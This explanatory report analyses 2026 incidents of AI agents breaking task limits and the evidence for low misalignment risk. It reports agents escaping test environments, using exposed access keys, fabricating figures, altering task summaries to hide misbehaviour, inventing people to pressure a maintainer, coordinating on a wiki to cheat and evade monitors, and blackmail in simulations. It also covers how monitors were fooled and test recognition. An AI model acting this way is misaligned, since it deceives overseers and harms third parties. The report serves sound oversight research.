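The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

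AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, and it left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admitted that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

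According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought they were part of a fictional exercise. Faulty task instructions contributed in a number of runs by leading the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. In some others, the agent had everything it needed to succeed within the rules but broke them anyway.

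It is also unclear whether the agents broke an explicit rule. AISI wrote that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using the open internet in this way or manipulating people. But Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that OpenAI described its agents' actions as violations of the rules on internet access. If AISI is right, the actions were "unauthorised" only in the sense that any sensible operator would have forbidden them.

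### A German wiki and OpenAI's later disclosures

On 4 September an outside research group, the Nightingale Collective, reported the next large case, in which OpenAI agents had been using a German programming wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

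The immediate burden fell on the wiki's volunteers. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June, and two weeks later agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. When the agents noticed the deletions, they started making backup copies. These agents were probably in training, because the dates overlap with training runs in which, according to OpenAI, agents had found unintended ways onto the internet.

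OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Volunteers have since found signs of agents on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. These finds are much weaker evidence. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most consist of a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation and that nobody has traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

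OpenAI then published six more cases, which ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises. Two involved the summaries a model writes so it can continue a long task. In one, an unreleased model altered its summaries to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this kind of editing. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour.

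In the third case, a user asked for earnings figures. The model looked for access keys that other people had accidentally exposed, used them without permission and, when it still couldn't get the figures, made them up. In the fourth, a user wanted a source for an answer about the sizes of lakes, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The last two cases resembled the Hugging Face attack on a smaller scale. In one, agents used a software repository as a message board, and in the other, they shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local files.

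In another incident, a model that OpenAI was using internally was competing in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It left its isolated environment to post its result. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that six later record-breaking entries used what it had posted. The agent's work was evidently useful, but OpenAI had still lost control over what left its systems.

### Settings and motives

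The table also includes the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, which happened during customers' use.

| Incident | Setting | Apparent motive | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Test | Passing the test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Test | Completing the exercise | Anthropic |
| AISI's ten runs | Test | Completing the exercise | AISI |
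| German wiki | Probably training | Cheating on tasks and avoiding monitors | Outside researchers |
| Altered summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol | Training | Hiding mistakes or misbehaviour | OpenAI |
| Altered summaries, unreleased model | Unclear | Avoiding a restriction | OpenAI |
| Exposed access keys | A user's request | Finishing the task | OpenAI |
| Contest entry | Internal use | Reporting a result | OpenAI |
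| Replit and PocketOS | Customer use | Finishing the task | The customers |

None of these accounts describes an agent with a goal of its own that went beyond its task, such as weakening safety research or influencing a later model. The closest examples come from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents collected access they didn't immediately need and passed on their notes as their runs ended. But they did this to help other agents cheat on the same benchmark.

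The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic's reversal shows how misleading this can be, and an agent with a dangerous long-term goal would have reason not to write it down. But the agents at OpenAI wrote openly about cheating, stolen credentials and falsified records. An agent concealing a larger plan would probably have been more careful about these smaller offences too.

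### What the numbers can support

AISI's figures are the closest to a real rate of misbehaviour, because AISI knows how many runs there were and reviewed them all. Agents misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent, but the rate differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
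|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11 to 35 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, because some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind. More importantly, the figure comes from one hacking test with an open internet connection, no filters and some faulty tasks, so a company can't use it to predict how many of its invoice-processing agents will deceive a stranger.

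About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. They were about 58 percent of the 1,200 agents that had found the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If it launched 30,000, about 2 percent took part. The agents recruited, instructed and pressured one another, so their decisions to take part were not independent. Statistically, the attack is closer to one event than to 700, and a repeat of the same test might produce no attackers or several thousand.

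After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs.

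That rate understates how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because in most of those runs it couldn't reach an outside system. The right denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could reach real systems and had some reason to misuse them, which Anthropic has not published. The rate would be one in 1,000 if there were 7,000 such runs, and one in 10 million if there were 70 million.

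Neither of the smaller totals gives the number of runs that had live internet access. A web address can appear in a transcript without any live connection, so the 9.2 million will include many runs that could not have gone wrong in this way. The first search covered 141,000 hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It found six of the seven runs, or about one in every 23,500 tests. This rate is closer to the right comparison, but the 141,000 tests still include some that had no access.

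The count of incidents may also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a group of transcripts. The larger search found all four known incidents, but a method that detects only 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. If the larger search works reasonably well, incidents this severe were very rare in the records Anthropic searched. The records it lists come mainly from tests, training and subagents (agents that other agents start), so the result is weak evidence about customers' use.

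### Missing cases

How these cases came to light suggests there are others. The victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI had found that its own agents were involved. Outsiders made the wiki public, and Anthropic came across its fourth incident while preparing for an investigation of the first three. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

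Some kinds of misbehaviour are also much easier to find than others. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's models mostly seemed to leave their isolated environments in order to report that they had finished their tasks. They may rarely leave for other reasons, or OpenAI may learn of an escape only when the agent announces it.

Developers choose which cases to publish, and their choices can mislead in either direction. A company may hold back an embarrassing case, as OpenAI did with the wiki. It may also publish the most striking cases, which can make rare behaviour look common. OpenAI warned that its six reports described individual instances and should not be used to judge frequency. It did not say how many runs it had searched, so readers could not work out the frequency.

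OpenAI released the six cases together with a framework for future disclosures. Any employee can now flag a case of misalignment for investigation and ask OpenAI to publish it. Each report will describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it plans to do about it. OpenAI admitted that it had often delayed disclosure until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. Under the framework, it can publish a case before it has fixed the problem, which should shorten these delays.

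But OpenAI's own technical staff decide whether to publish a case, so outsiders can't tell whether a month without reports had no cases or only unpublished ones. The industry also has no common standards. The wiki episode led Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, to ask whether it proved the need for mandatory requirements. OpenAI and everyone else would learn more from the company's framework if each report also gave the number of transcripts searched and the number of runs in which the agent could have done the same thing.

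Information is scarcest about how agents behave in customers' hands. A developer keeps transcripts of its own tests and can search them, but a customer's agent may work on private systems that the developer cannot see. Customers may not recognise an unauthorised action, and those that do have little reason to publicise it. The Replit and PocketOS cases became known because the people affected chose to talk about them. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Both may be right, but neither has published how many customer sessions anyone has examined.

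### Failures of containment, or a disposition?

There are good reasons to see the large incidents as failures of containment and task design. The testers had told the agents to hack something, removed the usual filters and, deliberately or by mistake, left a route to the internet. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

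Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. On this view, the remedy is mostly better engineering, including designing tasks that an agent can safely abandon.

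The other view is that the incidents show that agents tend to continue a task past its limits, and that better isolation would remove the opportunity but not the tendency. Models from two companies did this in tests run by three organisations. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when a legitimate solution was available, and many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack after acknowledging that it was out of scope. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to its main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating.

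Both can be true, because an agent needs an opportunity as well as a disposition to do this kind of harm. But isolation is a much better remedy during testing than at work, because a tester can cut an agent off from the internet, while the payroll agent needs access to the code that handles bank details to do its work. If the disposition persists, the harm agents can do will grow as companies give them more access.

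The two views also lead to different predictions. If containment was the main problem, incidents should become rare as developers repair their tests, even while agents gain more access elsewhere. If the disposition matters more, similar behaviour should keep appearing in ordinary work, where nobody has asked the agent to attack anything. The request for earnings figures is a small example, since the model used other people's keys outside any hacking exercise. It is only one case, though, and the disposition may not be fixed. In Anthropic's simulated repeats of its incidents, newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5.

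## How strong is the case that the risk from misaligned agents is low?

Agents that overstep their tasks may still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave the most detailed public argument for this view in section 2 of its August 2026 risk report. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

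The argument for low risk is fairly strong on what the models could do. Most routes to lasting harm involve many difficult steps, and mid-2026 models probably couldn't complete them all without leaving traces. The argument is weaker on what the models might be inclined to do, because Anthropic infers much of that from not having seen worse behavior.

### How Anthropic divides up the harm

Anthropic first separates out two kinds of harm: harm through routes it has not listed, and harm from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose. That leaves misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides this into three kinds:

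- *Known misalignment* is behaviour that Anthropic has already observed, such as overeager attempts to finish a task.
- *Unknown pervasive misalignment* is severe and would show in most situations, but Anthropic has missed it.
- *Unknown context-dependent misalignment* is also severe and also missed, but would show only in certain situations.

The expected harm from each kind is the product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is to exist (*e*), how likely it is to lead to severe harm if it exists (*s*), and how likely that harm is to escape mitigation (*m*). The total is therefore

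*e*₁*s*₁*m*₁ + *e*₂*s*₂*m*₂ + *e*₃*s*₃*m*₃,

with one product for each kind, in the order of the list. Anthropic defends most of the factors with a numbered claim.

| Kind of misalignment | Exists | Leads to severe harm | Escapes mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
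| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with the next factor (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

An example with invented numbers shows which entries matter most. Suppose the factors are 1, 0.001 and 0.1 for known misalignment; 0.01, 0.5 and 0.4 for pervasive misalignment; and 0.1, 0.005 and 0.1 for context-dependent misalignment. The products are 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.00005, so pervasive misalignment accounts for about 93 percent of the total. Raising the chance that pervasive misalignment exists from 1 percent to 3 percent would nearly triple the total, while tripling the chance that known misalignment leads to severe harm would raise it by less than a tenth.

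The shares would change with other numbers, but the table suggests a similar pattern. Anthropic does not claim that unknown pervasive misalignment would be unlikely to do severe harm, and has only modest confidence that it could prevent that harm. Its case that this risk is low depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

### The eight claims

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic uses to evaluate and oversee them. A model with such capabilities might plan a harmful code change without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, or perform badly on a test without anyone suspecting it could do better. Claim 1 supports the other claims, because a lack of observed misconduct is reassuring only if models can't easily hide it. It does not correspond to any one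 factor in the formula.

Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic considers the behaviour it has seen concerning but not catastrophic, and thinks the models were mostly trying to do a good job at their tasks. It also reports no evidence of covert misalignment, but this lack of evidence means little if Claim 1 is wrong, and Anthropic says that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still listed a review of the transcripts of AISI's tests as planned work on 9 September. In those tests, Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer. The lack of this review is a significant gap because Mythos 5 is one of the two main models in the argument.

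Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four supporting arguments:

- Earlier models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. This argument explicitly assumes Claim 1.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, so misalignment that arose by accident would probably be noticeable too. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the attack on Hugging Face.
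- A model is unlikely to misbehave across most of its work if nothing similar appeared during training.
- Anthropic's *alignment assessment*, a set of tests and reviews of the model's behaviour, would probably have found the problem. Anthropic believes that the assessment holds up against models that recognise tests, and that it has not accidentally trained models to do well on it.

Anthropic concludes from the first and last arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely", from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of four, together they cut them by a factor of 256. But a model good at hiding its misalignment could defeat all four at once, by behaving well in training, in tests and in earlier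 versions. If there is a 5 percent chance that the models are that good at hiding, the combined argument cuts the odds by much less than a factor of 256.

Claim 4 applies similar arguments to context-dependent misalignment, but they are weaker here because misalignment that appears rarely leaves less evidence. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get so many things right to cause a catastrophe that current models are probably not capable enough. This is one of the stronger parts of the case because it would hold even if a model had a hidden tendency to misbehave. But it depends on accurate measurements of capability, which a model could distort by sandbagging.

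Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm inside the company, the argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would fall where monitoring covers them, the monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then respond in time. All four steps can be unlikely to hold together even if each is likely. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is 66 percent, and at 80 percent each it is 41 percent. Anthropic may well be more confident than that in some of the steps.

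Under Claim 5, Anthropic also judges that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and might be caught. It thinks it would probably stop an escape or an unapproved copy before either did catastrophic harm, and that outside customers use its models less than it does, and more cautiously. Claim 6 addresses the worst case, in which a model has pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic calls successful mitigation in this case only "somewhat likely".

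The last two claims concern the kinds of harm that Anthropic separated out at the start. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger, and its main support is that Anthropic tried to think of others. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because a capable hidden flaw would be hard to insert undetected and few people would have a motive. The point about difficulty is more convincing than the one about motive, since a foreign intelligence service, or an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model, could have a strong motive.

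Claims 2 to 6 all depend on Claim 1 to some degree, so an error there could raise several factors at once. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that a model is bad at hiding. If it is bad at hiding, the three factors for pervasive misalignment are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.2, and the risk is 0.0004. If it is good at hiding, they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the risk is 0.04. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each case, is about 0.0024. An analyst who averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get about 0.0007, less than a third of the correct answer. The formula can account for this dependence, but only if the analyst considers the factors together.

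### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, originally called alignment risk "low", but on 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. It raised the official rating to "low" about seven weeks later.

Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for its new risk rating. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It had not found a model with a dangerous hidden goal, so the new rating mainly reflects less confidence in the earlier reassurance. Readers also can't tell from a verbal label whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

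The incidents are a reason to be somewhat less confident that the risk is low, even if all the agents were only trying to pass tests. The earliest of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in January. The company's first search relied on an AI agent, and Anthropic did not find the incident until August, although the model had not hidden what it did. Blatant misconduct went unnoticed for seven months in some of the company's records, so careful misconduct could go unnoticed for longer.

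Anthropic also changed the order of its argument. In February, it began with what it expected from experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training, then turned to its alignment assessment. In August, it began with covert capability, which makes the argument easier to criticise because readers can see which assumption to examine.

### How much finding nothing proves

Finding no misconduct is more reassuring when the checks were likely to catch any that existed. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance, before testing, of having a dangerous hidden tendency. Suppose also that the tests never raise a false alarm, and that they find nothing.

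If the tests would expose such a tendency 95 percent of the time, the probability that a model has the tendency and still passes is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005. The probability that a model lacks the tendency and passes is 0.90. The chance that a passing model has the tendency is therefore 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.6 percent. If the tests would expose it only 30 percent of the time, that chance is 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or about 7 percent. The risk that remains after the same clean result is about 13 times as high with the weaker tests.

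More tests help if they miss the tendency for different reasons. If ten independent tests each have a 30 percent chance of detecting it, a model with the tendency would pass them all less than 3 percent of the time, and ten clean results would reduce the remaining risk to about 0.3 percent. But if there is a 50 percent chance that such a model can recognise every test and behave well throughout, the remaining risk after ten clean results is about 5 percent, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

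Claim 1 is in effect a claim that the detection rate is high. Anthropic can't establish this only by pointing out that it has caught no model hiding anything, because it would also catch none if models hid things well. Anthropic lists four limitations of the argument, and three of them, if true, would directly lower the detection rate. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The fourth limitation is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

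Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude might spot a gap in the reasoning that people had overlooked. But its approval is weak evidence against covert misalignment, the most important case, because a covertly misaligned model would also have reason to approve an argument that it was safe.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that its methods for measuring this are imperfect and that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers think. Anthropic says a model might deliberately underperform in an assessment because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, even when the test calls for it, or because it wants to improve its chances of being deployed or reduce the monitoring it faces.

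The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it writes that it may be in one. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such remarks in about 13 percent of transcripts from its automated audits. This figure is best read as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers also suppressed some of the internal activity they associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. This is better evidence than a count of remarks because it shows what changes when recognition is weaker, though researchers can't be sure they suppressed all of it.

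*Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) suggests how large the effect can be. Aengus Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 manage email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In a version that instructed the model to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs where it stated that it was in a test.

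The model was not randomly assigned to believe the situation was real or a test, so some other difference between the runs might explain part of the gap. But if belief caused the whole gap and the model recognised a test 80 percent of the time, it would blackmail in about 16 percent of test runs, while a model that always believed the situation was real would do so in about 55 percent. Testers could correct for this if they could reliably measure how often the model recognises a test, but models' own statements are a poor measure.

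OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found a related problem in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about explicit rules against deception, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the model more likely to mention that it was in a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

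Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may also do real damage because it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's four incidents, models attacked real systems while often describing them as simulated. More realistic tests address the first problem but not the second, which calls for models that avoid serious harm even when they think a situation is probably fake.

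### What the simulations can show

Automated alignment audits let researchers test many more situations than people could stage by hand. In Petri, an audit tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one AI model plays the user and invents the results that the tested model's tools return, while another scores the conversation for problems such as deception. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report a fictional company's supposed wrongdoing even when it was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to respond more to how the story was told than to any harm, which is a reason to be careful with both good and bad results from invented settings.

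High-stakes simulations are more elaborate. In the email experiment, the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few good options and placed the compromising information where the model would find it. The company, the executive and the affair were fictional. The researchers tested sixteen models from several developers, and at least some models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail in some scenarios. The behaviour was therefore not peculiar to Claude, but we can't infer from such contrived scenarios how often an ordinary office agent would do the same.

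Lynch, Hughes and colleagues later described four more kinds of failure, again in simulations. Agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that frontier models can fail in these ways, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

The mislabelled transcripts matter especially for Anthropic's argument. Developers use AI to read and grade transcripts because there are too many for people to read. If a monitor flags 95 percent of serious misconduct, but the model that sorts the flagged transcripts wrongly clears half of those cases, the overall detection rate is only 47.5 percent. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal the problem, because the error happens after the monitor has flagged the transcripts.

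Some tests also switch off safeguards that would operate in normal use. Anthropic runs some tests this way to measure a model's baseline behaviour, according to a company research post summarised in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Such a test can make a product look more dangerous than it is, while evaluation awareness can make the same model look safer than it is. These errors won't reliably cancel out. To find out whether its payroll agent will misuse bank details, a company needs to test the agent with its actual permissions and safeguards, preferably in a test that looks like an ordinary day's work.

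In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that the results are fragile, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". It warned that small choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change a score, and that single-prompt tests can miss problems that develop over a long conversation. It recommended comparing AI graders with human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. These requirements also make sense for the tests behind Claims 2 to 4.

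### Trying to fool the monitors

A person can test Claim 1 without relying on a model's honesty by playing the misaligned agent. A METR researcher did this for several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

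This is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because it came from an outsider who was trying to succeed. It also shows how much the case for low risk depends on models thinking in text that monitors can read. The researcher could plan silently, and a model would be closer to that position if it could plan a complicated attack without writing down the important steps, or could write misleading ones.

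Some of Anthropic's training may have made written reasoning less trustworthy. Mowshowitz lists several problems from another part of the August report, including that models' written reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. He also lists an instance in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Even a monitor that reliably detects misconduct in the work it covers will miss everything else. If it detects 95 percent of misconduct but covers only 80 percent of the places where misconduct could occur, it detects 76 percent overall.

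Newer models' reasoning may already be harder to monitor. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. If accurate, this is direct evidence against Claim 1 for those models. However, the article gives no rates, and outsiders can't check the tests. It also doesn't show that Mythos 5 or Model 2 could do the same in July. An argument about covert capability can become outdated with the next model, so Anthropic would need to measure that capability again for each new model.

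### What outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case several times, with very different levels of access. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this also held for future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so METR could check whether the public version left out anything important. METR accepted the "very low" rating but not all of Anthropic's reasoning.

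METR again saw an unredacted report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one. Outside reviewers can therefore assess changes to a risk report as well as a finished version.

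The October 2026 review of the August argument was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could assess whether the conclusion followed from the evidence in that report, but they could not search transcripts for evidence Anthropic had missed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The 2025 response was similar in accepting the rating but doubting the argument for it.

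METR's agreement provides some support, because METR has experience with other developers' models and may have its own reasons for thinking the risk is low. But it is weaker evidence than a second measurement would be. If Anthropic's internal report overstated the detection rate, a reviewer who relied on that report could easily repeat the error.

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that its feedback did not change any of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can still distort the public record. If a company blocked one critical review in five, readers would see only the other four and might not know that a fifth existed. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under better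 terms. METR had extensive non-public data, and although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted.

### Four companies compared

The broadest outside study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk of *rogue deployments*, in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. It tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence. It also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work.

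METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but they had no editorial control over it. METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. These terms are better than giving the companies a veto, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence it could not publish.

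METR organised the findings around means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (what they could get away with inside the company). In a podcast episode about the report, Robert Wiblin says METR concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal" rogue deployments at all four companies. A rogue deployment might, for example, try to acquire more computing power.

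METR's finding can be consistent with a low risk of catastrophe, because an agent that starts a small unapproved process has not yet kept it running, hidden it or used it to do lasting damage. To take invented numbers, if an agent had a 20 percent chance of starting a rogue deployment in a given year, a 5 percent chance of then keeping it hidden long enough to matter and a 2 percent chance of then using it to cause catastrophic harm, the overall chance would be one in 5,000. The last two probabilities could rise quickly as models improve. The finding suggests that developers can no longer count on agents being unable to start a rogue deployment, so the case for low risk has to rest more on the later steps.

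The findings also suggest that the problem extends beyond Anthropic. Anthropic has published more about this danger than other developers, so readers can find more faults in its argument. Agents from companies that have published no argument may have similar means, motives and opportunities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) is a more general assessment. The United Nations General Assembly established the panel in 2025 to document scientific agreement and disagreement without recommending policies. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the 40 experts who produced the report found that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking. They wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of such violations is accumulating.

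Anthropic could accept both statements and still rate the risk as low, because an agent can violate instructions without causing a catastrophe. The panel's statement is more useful against the stronger claim that testing has shown agents to be safe, which nobody should make. A government would need to know how often agents violate instructions when they have enough access to do serious damage, and how often somebody stops them in time.

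## How could faster AI research cause harm?

The case that misaligned agents pose a low risk depends partly on limits to what current models can do. Faster AI research could remove those limits before developers or governments are ready. It could also cause harm even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted, for instance by giving one country far more powerful technology than its rivals have.

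Both dangers come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI, which then does more research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good expected that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can include agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres. It does not require one program to rewrite its own code. The loop sustains itself only if each round of improvement helps produce the next, so a rise in AI's share of the research work is not enough to show that it does.

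### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, so that progress can come only from better software. Let *A* be the level of software. When *A* doubles, a developer can run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips, or get the same benefit from smarter or faster ones. In a simple model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*A*^(*b*(*r* − 1)).

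*b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *r* measures the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1.5, software doubles one and a half times each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Improving software provides more research effort, but it also uses up the easier improvements. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the extra effort outweighs the added difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1. With *b* = 1 and *r* = 1.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

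| Returns *r* (with *b* = 1) | First five doublings, in months | Time to improve 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 81 months |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the outcome "foom" if progress accelerates and "fizzle" if it slows, using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms.

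If *r* stayed at 1.5, the doublings would shorten so quickly that software would become infinitely good after about 41 months, which is impossible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a version of this model that limits how good software can get and lowers *r* with each doubling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Progress then slows, although software may still be far from the limit.

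### How strong the loop might be

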